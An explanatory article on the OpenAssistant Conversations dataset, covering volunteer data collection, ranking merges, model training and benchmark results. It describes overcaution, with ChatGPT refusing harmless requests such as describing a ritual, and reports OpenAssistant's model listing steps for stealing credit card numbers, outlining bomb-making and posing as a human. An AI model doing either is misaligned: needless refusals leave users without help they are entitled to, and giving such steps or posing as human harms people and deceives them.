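# OpenAssistant Conversations: an open, volunteer-made dataset for training chat models from human feedback

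## The OpenAssistant project and why it wanted open feedback data

OpenAssistant Conversations is a public collection of written conversations for training AI chat assistants. Volunteers wrote nearly all of it, playing both user and assistant, and also rated messages and ranked competing replies. The first release, OASST1, dates from April 2023 and holds 161,443 messages. The paper *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) describes how the project gathered the data and what models it trained on them. Its April 2023 preprint and its October 2023 revision for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, differ in some of their claims.

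The project began as an attempt to copy ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022. Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning YouTuber and one of the founders, recalled in the Super Data Science Podcast episode *OpenAssistant* (2023) that OpenAI had not disclosed exactly how it built ChatGPT. The volunteers therefore worked from a paper OpenAI had published some months earlier about InstructGPT, a related system.

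### The InstructGPT recipe

A large language model starts out as a base model, which has learned only to predict how a text continues. Given a question, a base model may answer it or continue with more questions, because the web pages it learned from do both. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI's base model GPT-3 was turned into an assistant in three stages.

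OpenAI began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write the reply they would want an assistant to give to a prompt, and the base model learns to imitate these demonstrations. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for this step. The writers came from a team of about 40 contractors that it hired through Upwork and Scale AI and chose with a screening test.

Next came the reward model, a second model that gives any reply a score predicting how well people would like it. Its training data are rankings. For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors put between four and nine replies in order, most of them replies that the SFT models had generated. A ranking of K replies contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so one sitting yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons. For every pair, training pushes down the quantity

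loss = −log σ( r(preferred reply) − r(rejected reply) )

where r is the score and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The gap between two scores thus stands for the odds that a person prefers one reply to the other. If the preferred reply scores one point higher, the reward model in effect gives the human choice a 73% chance and the loss is about 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the chance falls to 27% and the loss rises to about 1.31.

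The last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The SFT model writes replies to a further 31,000 or so prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the SFT model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Nobody labels anything at this point, because the reward model stands in for the contractors. It is an imperfect stand-in, and a model that chases its scores hard enough will find replies that score well and read badly. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the score:

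score − β · log( probability of the reply now / probability under the SFT model )

A penalty, scaled by β, increases as the model drifts further from what it learned by imitation. Developers can then collect new rankings of the improved model's responses and repeat the process.

With InstructGPT, a modest amount of human work more than made up for a hundredfold difference in model size. OpenAI's contractors preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the plain GPT-3 with 175 billion. The judges were mostly the same people whose preferences had shaped the model, which could have biased the result. But Ouyang and colleagues also hired contractors who had produced none of the training data, and they favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate.

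The recipe also needed prompts. OpenAI got most of its prompts from customers who were trying early InstructGPT models on its website. Before those models existed, its contractors had to make prompts up, because people seldom sent plain instructions to GPT-3. A group of outsiders in December 2022 had no customers or contractors to supply prompts.

### What outsiders could use in early 2023

Kilcher told the Super Data Science Podcast that the open-source community lacked base models and, above all, datasets. Base models became available while the project was running. Meta published LLaMA for non-commercial use in February 2023, and the research group EleutherAI followed with Pythia, under a fully open licence. The data were a harder problem because OpenAI had published its method in detail but had not released the InstructGPT demonstrations and rankings.

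Many developers got around this by having a language model write the data. For Alpaca, a group at Stanford had an OpenAI model produce tens of thousands of instructions and answers. Köpf and colleagues objected that such datasets fall short in complexity, creativity and quality because they start from a fixed list of instruction types. Vicuna's prompts came from ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, so the objection about fixed lists does not apply, but ChatGPT still wrote every reply. The April version of the paper groups Vicuna with the synthetic datasets anyway.

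Köpf and colleagues called large-scale human feedback data "scarce" for open research, but that overstates the shortage of rankings. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, had put its helpfulness comparisons online by April 2022, when Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) promised in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* to add the harmlessness comparisons later. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) counts 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness in the collection. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) lists five more public preference datasets, two of them from OpenAI's earlier and narrower work on summarizing texts and on answering questions with a web browser. In *OpenAssistant*, an article for the German technology site heise, Hahn found Anthropic's data among the sources that the OpenAssistant project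 disclosed for its own RLHF work.

Anthropic's data could not replace the demonstrations, though, because a model had written all the replies. Crowdworkers chatted with the model and picked the better or worse of two replies. Few datasets had replies written by people. Databricks, a data-software company, had its employees write about 15,000 instructions and answers for its model Dolly, but published them only days before OASST1. The following table shows who wrote what.

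| Dataset | Who wrote the prompts | Who wrote the replies | Human preferences between replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | an OpenAI model | an OpenAI model | none |
| Vicuna | ChatGPT users | ChatGPT | none |
| Anthropic's comparisons | crowdworkers | Anthropic's models | a choice between two |
| Stanford Human Preferences | Reddit users | Reddit users | inferred from votes |
| Dolly | Databricks employees | Databricks employees | none |
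| OASST1 | volunteers | volunteers, with a small machine-written share | rankings by several people |

Only the last row combines replies that people wrote as the assistant with other people's rankings of those replies. This combination can be used for both SFT and training the reward model. The gap is better described as a lack of such data than as a general shortage of human feedback.

### The argument for opening the data

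Besides a free ChatGPT, Köpf and colleagues wanted the dataset to open up alignment research. They wrote that research on aligning language models had stayed within a few laboratories that could afford large-scale training and data collection. They argued that the resulting "monopolization of access to quality data" kept a larger and more varied group of researchers from working on alignment, which they considered one of the most important research problems of the time. "Democratizing" in the paper's subtitle refers to including those researchers by publishing the data.

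A year earlier, Bai and colleagues had argued much the same from inside one of those laboratories. They complained that sharing alignment data was not standard practice, and feared that AI as a whole could end up less safe if alignment became part of a company's "commercial moats". They wanted developers to keep such data separate from commercial data and share it openly. They also suggested that an independent organization with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could build a dataset of human preferences and give more of society a say in it. OpenAssistant was open and largely independent, but it had no comparable governance. It recorded the preferences of whoever chose to contribute on its website, within guidelines that the project had drafted.

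According to the paper, the laboratories had computing power as well as data. OpenAssistant's computing power was donated. The need for computing power has since become a smaller weakness in the argument for open data. By November 2023, Kilcher thought anyone could train a chat model, thanks to better open base models and low-rank adapters, a technique for training a small add-on instead of the whole model. He therefore considered the data the project's main success.

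Openness may also carry a risk. Bai and colleagues granted that language models can do harm but saw no such danger in alignment data. Yet in the same discussion they pointed out that anyone who can train a model to be harmless can "flip the sign" and train a harmful one. With a reward model, this means swapping the preferred and rejected replies in the loss. The two remarks are in some tension, though OASST1 probably adds little risk compared with the base models, which were public anyway.

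OASST1 opens up research on alignment to newcomers, but in a narrow sense of the word. For Köpf and colleagues, alignment means that a model's output serves its intended purpose and meets ethical and safety standards that people set. In practice, this training makes a model helpful and brings it into line with what its raters like. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values. In AI safety, the word often refers to the much more ambitious goal of making sure that a highly capable system never acts catastrophically against human interests. Kilcher kept the two apart. He was "a big fan" of an assistant that understands what its user wants and does it, and of the debate about AI that might destroy humanity he said, "I don't know how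 to engage with that, honestly." Bai and colleagues took the larger problem seriously, but acknowledged that their own work dealt with a model's average behaviour and left the worst case for later. OASST1 may help with the larger problem indirectly, by giving outsiders aligned models to study.

### From December 2022 to OASST2

The Decoder, an AI news site, says the project started in December 2022, shortly after ChatGPT appeared, while the programmer Simon Willison says it started in January. Both dates fit the evidence, since Oliver Stanley, who co-wrote the paper, had been working on the project for four months by mid-April, and the oldest message in the published data dates from 16 January 2023. The organizers seem to have spent the first weeks building the website.

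The Decoder names four founders: Andreas Köpf, Yannic Kilcher, Huu Nguyen and Christoph Schuhmann. Hahn describes Köpf and Kilcher as the driving force and LAION as the association behind the project. LAION was already well known for the image datasets that made the image generator Stable Diffusion possible. Its formal role in OpenAssistant was smaller than Hahn's description suggests, since the paper's acknowledgements credit it with legal input and with serving as the website's official addressee. Redmond AI donated the computing power for training. Stability AI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, paid for the machines that ran the finished models, and Weights & Biases supplied software for tracking experiments.

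OpenAssistant planned to build an assistant as well as a dataset. According to the introductory page of its code repository, *Open Assistant*, the project planned to follow the three InstructGPT steps as fast as possible, starting with more than 50,000 pairs of prompts and responses, and then build an assistant that could look things up and operate other software. The assistant was also meant to be small enough to run on a single high-end consumer graphics card, according to documentation hosted by LAION.

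On 15 April 2023 the project released the dataset, its code and a first set of models, along with a volunteer study in which one of the models came close to ChatGPT. Kilcher, in *OpenAssistant RELEASED! The world's best open-source Chat AI!*, invited everyone to use the data for free. The project also opened a free public chat service, which ran on a 30-billion-parameter version of LLaMA. Stanley (2023) explained in a blog post that day that the service recorded conversations and users' ratings so that the project could improve later datasets and models. Meta's terms restricted the LLaMA models to research, but the Pythia model could be used commercially.

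Sources give different licences for the dataset. Stanley's post describes it as a "permissive Creative Commons license", and Kilcher, speaking from memory months later, also believed it was Creative Commons. OpenAssistant lists the licence as Apache 2.0 on the dataset card, the page that accompanies the files on Hugging Face, and the European Open Source AI Index lists the same licence for the project. The card is the better authority because it comes with the data. Apache 2.0 permits commercial use and modification if users keep the licence and copyright notices.

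The project lasted less than a year. Kilcher announced that it was complete in a video of 24 October 2023. *OpenAssistant is Completed* (Willison, 2023) summarizes the video, in which the organizers declared the project a success because other teams were already training on the data, and admitted that they could no longer justify the effort of running the infrastructure and the moderation teams. Labour was free, but collecting messages still required a working website and people to keep out spam and abuse. Kilcher also said that public interest was fading.

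Collection continued until 5 November, and Köpf set up the repository for the final dataset, OASST2, on 24 December. OASST2 also carries the Apache 2.0 licence. Its data starts in January 2023, so it contains most of the earlier release, and a model trained on both will see many of the same messages twice. The project stored its conversations as trees, each made up of an opening prompt and all the replies and follow-ups that branch from it. The card for OpenAssistant's *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)* lists 13,854 finished trees with 135,174 messages, against 10,364 trees with 88,838 messages in OASST1. The number of messages in finished trees grew by half, while the total number of trees, finished or not, rose by only 6%. It seems that after April the remaining volunteers mostly extended and completed conversations that others had begun.

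## How volunteers wrote, checked and ranked the conversations

In OASST1's conversation trees, the opening prompt and each later message from the prompter can have several competing replies. OpenAssistant's *oasst data*, the documentation for the file format, includes an example with ten messages. The opening prompt, "Why can't we divide by 0?", has two answers. One answer leads to a further question, which gets two replies about imaginary numbers. After the other, the prompter complains that maths is confusing, mentions irrational numbers and gets three replies. Any path down from the opening prompt is a thread, and it reads like an ordinary chat. This tree has five threads that run from the opening prompt to a final reply.

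A thread can serve as a demonstration for supervised fine-tuning, and the replies to one message can be ranked against each other. Those replies share the same conversation history, so the ranking reflects differences between the replies rather than differences in topic. The drawback of a tree is that its threads repeat material, so five threads with the same opening question have less variety than five separate conversations.

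### One task at a time

The website gave volunteers one task at a time: write an opening prompt, reply as the assistant, reply as the prompter, label a message, or rank the replies to a message. Volunteers could choose a type of task or get a random one, with the most needed types assigned more often. Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues explain that they divided the work this way because volunteers drop out. If someone left, others could still build on the tasks that person had finished.

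Before collecting the data, OpenAssistant had planned to make replying, labelling and ranking separate tasks. Its *Data Collection MVP*, a set of planning slides from 4 January, lists them as tasks people could do on a website or through a bot on the chat service Discord. The slides also describe the conversations the project wanted, in which a prompter has a task in mind and an assistant fulfils it, as opposed to small talk.

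Splitting the work among volunteers can make a conversation less coherent. The person who writes a follow-up may not have asked the original question, and so may only be guessing what the asker would want next. Several people with different knowledge and habits can also write the assistant's replies in one thread. The guidelines called for a consistent tone, but nobody was responsible for a conversation as a whole.

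### From opening prompt to finished tree

A new prompt had to pass a review and a lottery before anyone could answer it. Volunteers reviewed the prompt by labelling it, and if they judged it spam or otherwise unsuitable, its conversation tree ended in a state called "aborted low-grade".

Volunteers liked writing opening prompts and produced far more than the project could use, so the lottery selected only some for continuation. Replying as the assistant took longer and often required some research, although many volunteers reported enjoying it most. Under the published settings, no more than 100 trees could be active at once. When more than 1,000 prompts in one language were waiting, the website stopped asking for new ones in that language. Concentrating effort on a small number of trees gave them a chance of being finished but left most prompts unanswered.

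According to the paper, the lottery for opening prompts came before their review. The published files suggest the opposite order, because OpenAssistant's export of positively reviewed opening prompts includes some that were still in the lottery.

A prompt chosen in the draw entered the growing state. The website then handed out reply and labelling tasks until the tree reached its target size or another limit, such as a maximum depth of five messages. It prioritised messages with fewer than two replies, which makes sense because a ranking needs at least two. In the paper, a tree goes straight from growing to its end state, but LAION's *Get Message Tree State*, a page of documentation for the website's software, lists ten states, including separate ones for ranking, waiting in a ranking backlog, scoring and being ready for export. When a tree finished and a language had fewer than 20 active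 ranking tasks, the system took a waiting tree out of the backlog.

Moderators could halt a tree at any point, and the software halted one automatically when more than 25 people had skipped replying to one of its messages. This made room for a prompt that somebody might want to answer. But people skip difficult questions as well as bad ones, so the automatic rule probably skewed the finished trees towards questions that a layperson could answer.

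The published settings target nine messages per tree, allowing two assistant replies to each prompter message and one prompter follow-up to each assistant reply. Each message needs three reviews, and each set of competing replies needs three rankings.

| Part of the tree | Writing tasks | Reviewing tasks | Ranking tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening prompt | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Two assistant replies | 2 | 6 | 3 |
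| Two prompter follow-ups | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Four assistant replies | 4 | 12 | 6 |
| Total | 9 | 27 | 9 |

That makes 45 tasks, only a fifth of which involve writing. Real trees differed from this example because the project changed its settings during collection. For instance, the tree about division by zero has three replies under one follow-up.

### What the guidelines asked for

Volunteers worked from LAION's written *Guidelines*. In the assistant role they had to stay polite even to a rude prompter, state only what credible sources supported unless the prompter wanted something else, and ask for clarification when a request was unclear. If the prompter wanted an opinion, they had to present at least two common viewpoints without adopting any of them. They also had to write as though they were a language model, so they could not report the current weather, which an assistant could not access.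 On topics such as medicine or law, they had to add that a language model can be wrong. The human-written replies in OASST1 are therefore imitations of an AI assistant and may differ from how the same people would answer a friend.

For safety, the project drew on the idea of informed consent. The assistant should warn users about dangers and about its own weaknesses, and refuse only what is illegal or highly inappropriate, rather than whole categories of request. Prompters could not try to override the assistant's purpose or write requests it could only refuse. This rule helps keep harmful material out of a public dataset, but it probably leaves a model with few examples of how to refuse such requests, which real users do make.

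The guidelines encouraged prompters to write varied prompts, including questions from real life and questions for a search engine or a specialist, with different degrees of politeness and context. They also told prompters to leave no typos, so the prompts are probably tidier than those a public chat service receives.

Reviewers decided whether a message was spam and, for assistant replies, whether it failed the task. They could also tag a message as inappropriate, hateful, sexual, in the wrong language or containing personal information, and tagged messages went to a moderator. They rated quality, creativity, humour, politeness and harmlessness on five-point scales. The settings required the full set of labels for every opening prompt and assistant reply, but for only about one in ten prompter follow-ups.

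Replies that reviewers judged to be bad could stay in the dataset if too few of them marked the reply as spam. One finished tree in the published data starts with a question about monopsony, a market with a single buyer, but includes a reply about where to put some program code. The reviewers agreed that this reply failed the task, but only a third of them called it spam, so it stayed in the tree and was ranked last of three. The published threshold for accepting a message is 0.6, which probably refers to the share of reviewers who did not vote "spam". If so, a message with three reviewers stays after one spam vote and is removed after two. Poor replies are useful for training a reward model, which also needs rejected replies, but they can harm SFT, so anyone using the data for that has to pick out the better replies.

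The guidelines told rankers to put factual accuracy and helpfulness first and to ignore length and their own beliefs. Missing warnings, poor formatting and padding counted against a reply. A reply that admitted ignorance belonged below a correct answer but above a wrong one. The guidelines also asked for concise replies, but the October version of the paper shows that the website had a progress bar under the text box to encourage longer ones.

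### Merging several rankings into one

Because people's preferences vary, the project merged different people's rankings using ranked pairs, a method that Nicolaus Tideman proposed for elections. The method splits every ranking into comparisons between two replies and counts how many people preferred each one. It then accepts the results one by one, from the clearest to the narrowest, and skips any that contradict those it has already accepted.

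Suppose seven people rank three replies. Three of them choose the order A, B, C, two choose B, C, A, and two choose C, A, B. Then

- A beats B by 5 votes to 2,
- B beats C by 5 votes to 2,
- C beats A by 4 votes to 3.

Each reply loses to another, so no order can satisfy all three majorities. Ranked pairs accepts the two clear results, A over B and B over C. It skips the third, C over A, because adding it would complete a cycle. The final order is A, B, C.

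A now ranks above C, although four of the seven people preferred C. A reward model trained on this pair learns the minority's preference. A consistent order here requires overriding a majority, and ranked pairs limits the damage by overriding the narrowest one.

With only two replies, as in the ideal tree above, ranked pairs reduces to a majority vote. Three rankers who each choose one reply cannot tie. The method matters for larger sets, but three rankers can leave the order unresolved. If their rankings of three replies form a cycle, every pairwise result is 2 to 1, so there is no narrowest result to discard. The outcome then depends on a tie-break, which the paper's description omits.

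Merging the rankings also discards information about how much the rankers disagreed. The exported messages include each reply's final rank but not the individual rankings, so a unanimous preference looks the same as a split one.

### Points, flags and moderators

The project offered volunteers points instead of pay. They earned points for completing tasks, with more for demanding work such as replying as the assistant, and rose through levels and daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. To discourage rushed work, a large part of the points came later and depended on other people's judgments. A reply gained points if others ranked it highly and lost them if others marked it as spam or voted it down. This gives writers a reason to take care, but it may also teach them to write what rankers like, even if it is wrong, when the rankers have not checked the facts.

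Moderators had a separate leaderboard, the "Trollboard", which ranked users by the negative labels, reports and down-votes their contributions had received. This let a handful of moderators start with the users most likely to be troublemakers. They could delete single messages or everything a user had written. Because popularity affected the ranking, users could also rank high merely for being prolific or disliked, and moderators decided whether to act.

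Some deletions needed no moderator. The software removed replies that collected more than four red flags, and it ended the whole tree if the flags were on the opening prompt. This was quick, but a few determined users could in principle use it to remove a message they disliked. Deleting a message also meant deleting everything below it in the tree, because a follow-up makes no sense without the message it answers. Removing one bad reply could therefore remove several good messages by other people.

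Copying from ChatGPT was a particular worry because the project aimed to collect human writing, and the guidelines forbade it. According to the October version of the paper, the project banned users it caught copying, deleted their contributions, and searched for phrases such as "as a large language model". This search misses anyone who edits the phrase out, and Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that some ChatGPT text probably still needs to be filtered out.

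### What the volunteers produced

Both versions of the paper report that over 13,500 volunteers completed more than 625,000 tasks. The 161,443 messages are in 35 languages and have 461,292 quality ratings, an average of just under three each. Of these messages, 91,829 are prompter messages and 69,614 are assistant replies. Language models wrote 8,576 of the messages, and the sample message on the dataset card comes from an early OpenAssistant model.

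The messages belong to 66,497 trees, of which 52,159 (78%) are a lone prompt with no reply. Another 10,968 are complete and contain 92,365 messages, an average of 8.4 per tree, close to the target of nine. The remaining 3,400 or so had some replies but were unfinished or abandoned. If each lone prompt took one writing task and three reviews, those prompts took about 209,000 tasks, a third of the total. The lottery protected the growing trees from the excess of prompts, but volunteers still spent much of their effort on prompts that received no replies.

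English accounts for 71,956 messages and Spanish for 43,061, together about 71% of the dataset. The project grew out of an English-speaking community of machine-learning programmers, and well-known figures in the Spanish-speaking machine-learning community publicized it. Russian is third, with 9,089 messages. Twenty-two of the 35 languages have fewer than 1,000 messages each, and Slovak has only 19, so OASST1 has too little data in many of them to serve as a training set.

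The dataset card lists 10,364 trees as ready for export, 604 fewer than the paper counts as complete. The card describes the file of these trees as free of spam and deleted messages, which probably explains the difference, because removing an opening prompt removes its whole tree. The cleaning may be imperfect, though, because the card for OASST2 describes the corresponding file in the same words but includes 4,376 deleted messages in its statistics. Users can check, since each message has a field that records whether it was deleted.

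OpenAssistant recommends the ready trees for SFT and for training reward models. The other uses in this table follow from what the files contain.

| Export | Contents | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| Ready trees | 10,364 trees with 88,838 messages | SFT and reward models |
| All trees | 66,497 trees with 161,443 messages, including unfinished and halted trees | applying different filters, or studying the collection process |
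| Spam | messages that were deleted or failed review | building and testing spam filters |
| Prompts | accepted opening prompts, both from finished trees and from the lottery | RLHF, where the model writes the replies itself |

The spam file is not a fully reliable source of bad examples, because messages were often deleted for having the wrong language tag. A good Catalan answer could end up there if its author had left the website set to Spanish.

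## Training models on the data and testing them

The project trained its models in the same three stages as InstructGPT. It started from other groups' published base models, first Pythia and LLaMA, and later Falcon-40B from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

### Turning threads into training text

For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues sampled threads from the conversation trees and wrote each one out as a single text, with special markers where each role's turn begins and ends. The base model predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it, and training counts its errors only on the assistant's tokens. The prompter's words serve as context, so the model learns to answer prompts rather than write them.

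One of the early Pythia models has a page of its own, OpenAssistant's *Open-Assistant SFT-4 12B Model*, which lists the settings. The project used conversations from before 25 March 2023 in 20 European languages, although the page calls the model English, and added Alpaca's machine-written instructions. It mixed in other data for later models too. The October version of the paper prints the recipe for one Falcon model:

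| Source | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 29,899 | 34% |
| Half of Vicuna's ChatGPT conversations | 16,963 | 19% |
| Dolly | 14,250 | 16% |
| Half of Code Alpaca, a set of programming tasks | 9,510 | 11% |
| Questions and answers from Wikipedia | 9,434 | 11% |
| Grade-school maths | 8,351 | 9% |

The volunteers' conversations are the largest source of training data, but they make up only a third of the 88,407 examples. Another 30% comes from the Vicuna and Code Alpaca portions, where OpenAI's models wrote the replies, and the paper criticizes this kind of machine-written data. The OpenAssistant portion may not exactly match the public release, because it comes from a file that the project exported on 2 June, seven weeks after it released OASST1.

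Mixing sources makes sense for building a good assistant, but it obscures what the volunteers' data contributed. Only one model, a version of Falcon-40B called sft-top1, is described as trained on OASST1 alone.

### From rankings to reinforcement learning

To make a reward model, the project took a language model and replaced the layer that predicts the next token with one that produces a single number, the score for the last reply in a conversation. The project trained this model on pairs of replies from the merged rankings, using the same loss as OpenAI. If the model gives the volunteers' preferred reply 1.2 and the other 0.4, the loss is −log σ(1.2 − 0.4), or about 0.37, and training pushes the two scores further apart. If the scores were reversed, the loss would be about 1.17 and its gradient with respect to the scores would be more than twice as large.

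The reward model's loss depends only on the difference between the two replies' scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4. This is presumably why the project could add an optional term to keep the scores from drifting too far. It judged its reward models by how often they scored the higher-ranked reply above the other in pairs kept out of training.

For RLHF, the SFT model wrote replies to questions that nobody had answered. PPO then worked as it had for InstructGPT, with a penalty at each token for moving away from the SFT model. For example, if a reply scores 1.2 and PPO has made it 100 times as likely as it was under the SFT model, then with the penalty weight β at 0.1, the penalty for the whole reply is 0.1 × ln(100), or about 0.46, which leaves 0.74. A reply that scores 0.9 and has not changed in probability has no penalty, so it ends up with the higher reward.

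### The October benchmarks

In April 2023 the project's RLHF models were still in training. The October version of the paper includes one and replaces the earlier evidence with benchmark scores. According to that version, models trained on the data consistently did better than their base models.

The main comparison uses the average score on seven standard tests of reading, common sense and school science. Falcon-40B's average rose from 72.29 to 74.04 after training, while Pythia-12B's was practically unchanged, going from 60.33 to 60.28. The paper compares its 30-billion-parameter LLaMA models with a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model, so that comparison mixes the effects of training and size. Together, these results don't show consistent improvement. Small changes are unsurprising, though, because the tests mostly measure what a model learned before fine-tuning, and SFT mainly trains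 it to hold a conversation.

RLHF had mixed effects on the LLaMA model. Its Vicuna Elo, a chess-style rating based on a language model's judgments of the replies, rose from 979 to 1068, a lead that corresponds to winning about 63% of comparisons. Its score on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python programs, fell from 0.20 to 0.15. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the drop is about eight problems and could be partly chance. The Elo gain is also uncertain, because LMSYS, the research group behind Vicuna, warned in *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) that such judges may favour longer answers regardless of quality.

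### Why reinforcement learning helped so little

Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues had written in April that RLHF could bring significant improvements. In October they attributed the weak results to a mismatch in the data. They had trained their reward model on rankings of human-written replies, then used it to score replies generated by a model. OpenAI's contractors, by contrast, had mostly ranked outputs from the company's own models.

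This is plausible. Volunteers' replies differ in effort, in spelling, and sometimes in whether they address the question at all, as with the reply about program code under the question on monopsony. A reward model can rank many pairs of these replies correctly by learning to spot carelessness. A trained model's replies are nearly always fluent, and the important difference between two of them may be that one contains an invented fact. The reward model has been trained on fewer pairs of that kind. PPO can make this worse by moving the model's replies further from anything the volunteers ranked.

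But this may not be the whole explanation. In April, Hahn found a synthetic dataset among the project's RLHF sources, in addition to Anthropic's comparisons of model-written replies. If the reward model behind the October results was also trained on those, its training data included some model-written text. A cleaner test would be to train two reward models on equal numbers of rankings, one on rankings of human replies and the other on rankings of model replies, and run PPO with each.

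If the explanation is right, OASST1's human-written messages make it useful for SFT but are a handicap for RLHF, because the same messages had to serve as both demonstrations and material for ranking. In July 2023, LMSYS released open data in which people voted between model-written replies. The dataset contains 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, its website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. According to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release*, the replies came from 20 models, including GPT-4.

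### The April comparison with ChatGPT

In the April version's main result, OpenAssistant's Pythia-12B nearly matched gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind the free ChatGPT. People preferred Pythia-12B's reply in 48.3% of comparisons, excluding ties. The paper also expresses this as 93.5% "as preferable", which is roughly Pythia-12B's win rate divided by gpt-3.5-turbo's.

The project drew 22 prompts from its own lottery and, on 11 April, generated one reply to each prompt from each model, using the same settings. Participants recruited through the project's Discord server and social media compared the replies in random order without seeing the models' names. The 348 submissions contained 7,042 comparisons. Many participants were probably supporters of the project, and hiding the names gave limited protection against bias because several of ChatGPT's replies included the phrase "As an AI language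 model".

The Pythia model was also trained on Alpaca, which weakens the result as evidence for OASST1 and is hard to reconcile with the abstract's description of the model as the first of its kind "trained on human data".

OpenAssistant's strong showing depended heavily on six prompts:

| Prompt | OpenAssistant | gpt-3.5-turbo | OpenAssistant's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ritual for summoning spirits | described such rituals in general | refused | 95% |
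| "Ethical hacking" to get users' credit card numbers | listed steps | refused | 84% |
| Rating a painkiller from 1 to 10 | gave it an 8 | gave no rating and suggested a doctor | 84% |
| Posing as a regular human | played along | explained that it was an AI | 81% |
| A street fight between Joe Biden and Joe Rogan | picked Biden | refused to speculate | 73% |
| Building a bomb | gave warnings, then general steps | refused | 72% |

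In all six cases, ChatGPT refused or avoided the request and OpenAssistant complied. Excluding these prompts, OpenAssistant won 1,415 of 4,142 decided comparisons, or about 34%. When both models attempted the task, ChatGPT's answer was often better. Asked for a Python program that collects data from the user and draws a bar graph, OpenAssistant wrote one that takes no input, and it won 30% of the votes. Asked about the origin of the word "barn", it gave an invented etymology and won 28%.

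Hahn made a similar criticism at the time. She put the win rate at about 40% without some positive outliers, and reported that the AI researcher Jeremy Howard had also objected to the claim of parity with ChatGPT. Removing only one side's best results will always lower its average. If ChatGPT's three most lopsided wins are removed along with the six prompts above, OpenAssistant's win rate rises back to 40%. The argument for excluding the six prompts is that they measure willingness to answer rather than the ability to answer well.

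Willingness to answer can be an advantage. Describing a ritual does little harm, and ChatGPT's refusal helped no one. For Hahn, the example shows why assistants should come from several sources rather than from one provider with its own preferences. The project's test of political leanings also found a model trained on the data more balanced than ChatGPT, but Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues called that result very preliminary.

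Participants preferred OpenAssistant's replies to the requests about the bomb and the credit cards, by 219 votes to 86 and 259 to 48, even though the project's guidelines prohibited such replies. OpenAssistant probably gave them partly because its training data contained few refusals.

The paper gives the 48.3% a 95% confidence interval of ±1.28 percentage points. That follows from treating the 5,889 decided votes as independent:

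1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 5,889) ≈ 0.0128

The votes are not independent, because around 300 people judged the same two replies to each prompt. More votes on the spirits question would measure the preference between those two replies more precisely, but would not show how the models would do on a new question. The sample size for predicting that is the number of prompts, 22. Across 20 of the prompts, OpenAssistant's win rate ranged from 8% to 95%, with a standard deviation of about 26 points. Dividing this by √22 and allowing for the small sample gives an interval of roughly ±12 points around the average win rate. The study is therefore compatible with anything from a clear loss to a clear win on prompts like these, and the interval does not account for who voted. The October version leaves the study out.

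### How the models did elsewhere

Chatbot Arena soon provided a better test. Visitors type whatever they like, receive replies from two unnamed models and vote for one. The site turned the votes into Elo ratings, in which a difference in rating predicts a win rate:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

The first ranking in *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), dated 3 May 2023, placed OpenAssistant's Pythia-12B third of nine models with 1065 points, behind Vicuna and Koala, another chatbot built on LLaMA. That ranking used only 4,700 votes and included no commercial models. A week later, *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (LMSYS, 2023) placed the model seventh of 13 with 928 points. Gpt-3.5-turbo had 1155, which implies that OpenAssistant's model had a win rate of about 21% against it. By 22 June the gap had narrowed slightly, raising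 the implied win rate to 23%.

These figures are well below both 48.3% and the 34% that remains without the six prompts. They are probably for much the same model, because LMSYS's August 2023 table links the entry to the Pythia model trained on OpenAssistant and Alpaca data, the same combination as in the April study. The Arena's prompts were far more varied and its voters had no particular connection to the project, so its estimate deserves more weight.

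The fall from 1065 to 928 does not mean that the model got worse. Elo ratings depend on the opponents, and all the open models lost points when the commercial ones joined. Comparing it with Alpaca-13B is more informative:

| Date of ranking | OpenAssistant Pythia-12B | Alpaca-13B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 May 2023 | 1065 | 1008 |
| 10 May 2023 | 928 | 904 |
| 22 June 2023 | 924 | 930 |
| 2 August 2023 | 915 | 923 |
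| 8 November 2023 | 890 | 898 |

OpenAssistant's early lead over Alpaca disappeared as votes accumulated, and the two were practically level in LMSYS's November table. Alpaca learned only from a machine's answers, but it had the better base model, so the result is less disappointing for human-written data than it first seems. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge where guessing would score 25, LMSYS recorded 48.1 for Alpaca and 27.0 for OpenAssistant's Pythia model.

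Dolly-V2-12B makes a fairer comparison because it also builds on Pythia. In June it had 850 points to OpenAssistant's 924, which implies OpenAssistant would win about 60% of head-to-head comparisons. But the training data still differ in more than one way, because OpenAssistant's model was also trained on Alpaca's examples.

The project got better results with a stronger base model. On MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 scores answers to 80 two-part questions on a ten-point scale, its LLaMA-30B model scored 6.41 in June 2023, compared with 4.32 for its Pythia model. The LLaMA model scored about the same as Vicuna-13B and Google's PaLM-Chat-Bison, but well below gpt-3.5-turbo, which scored 7.94.

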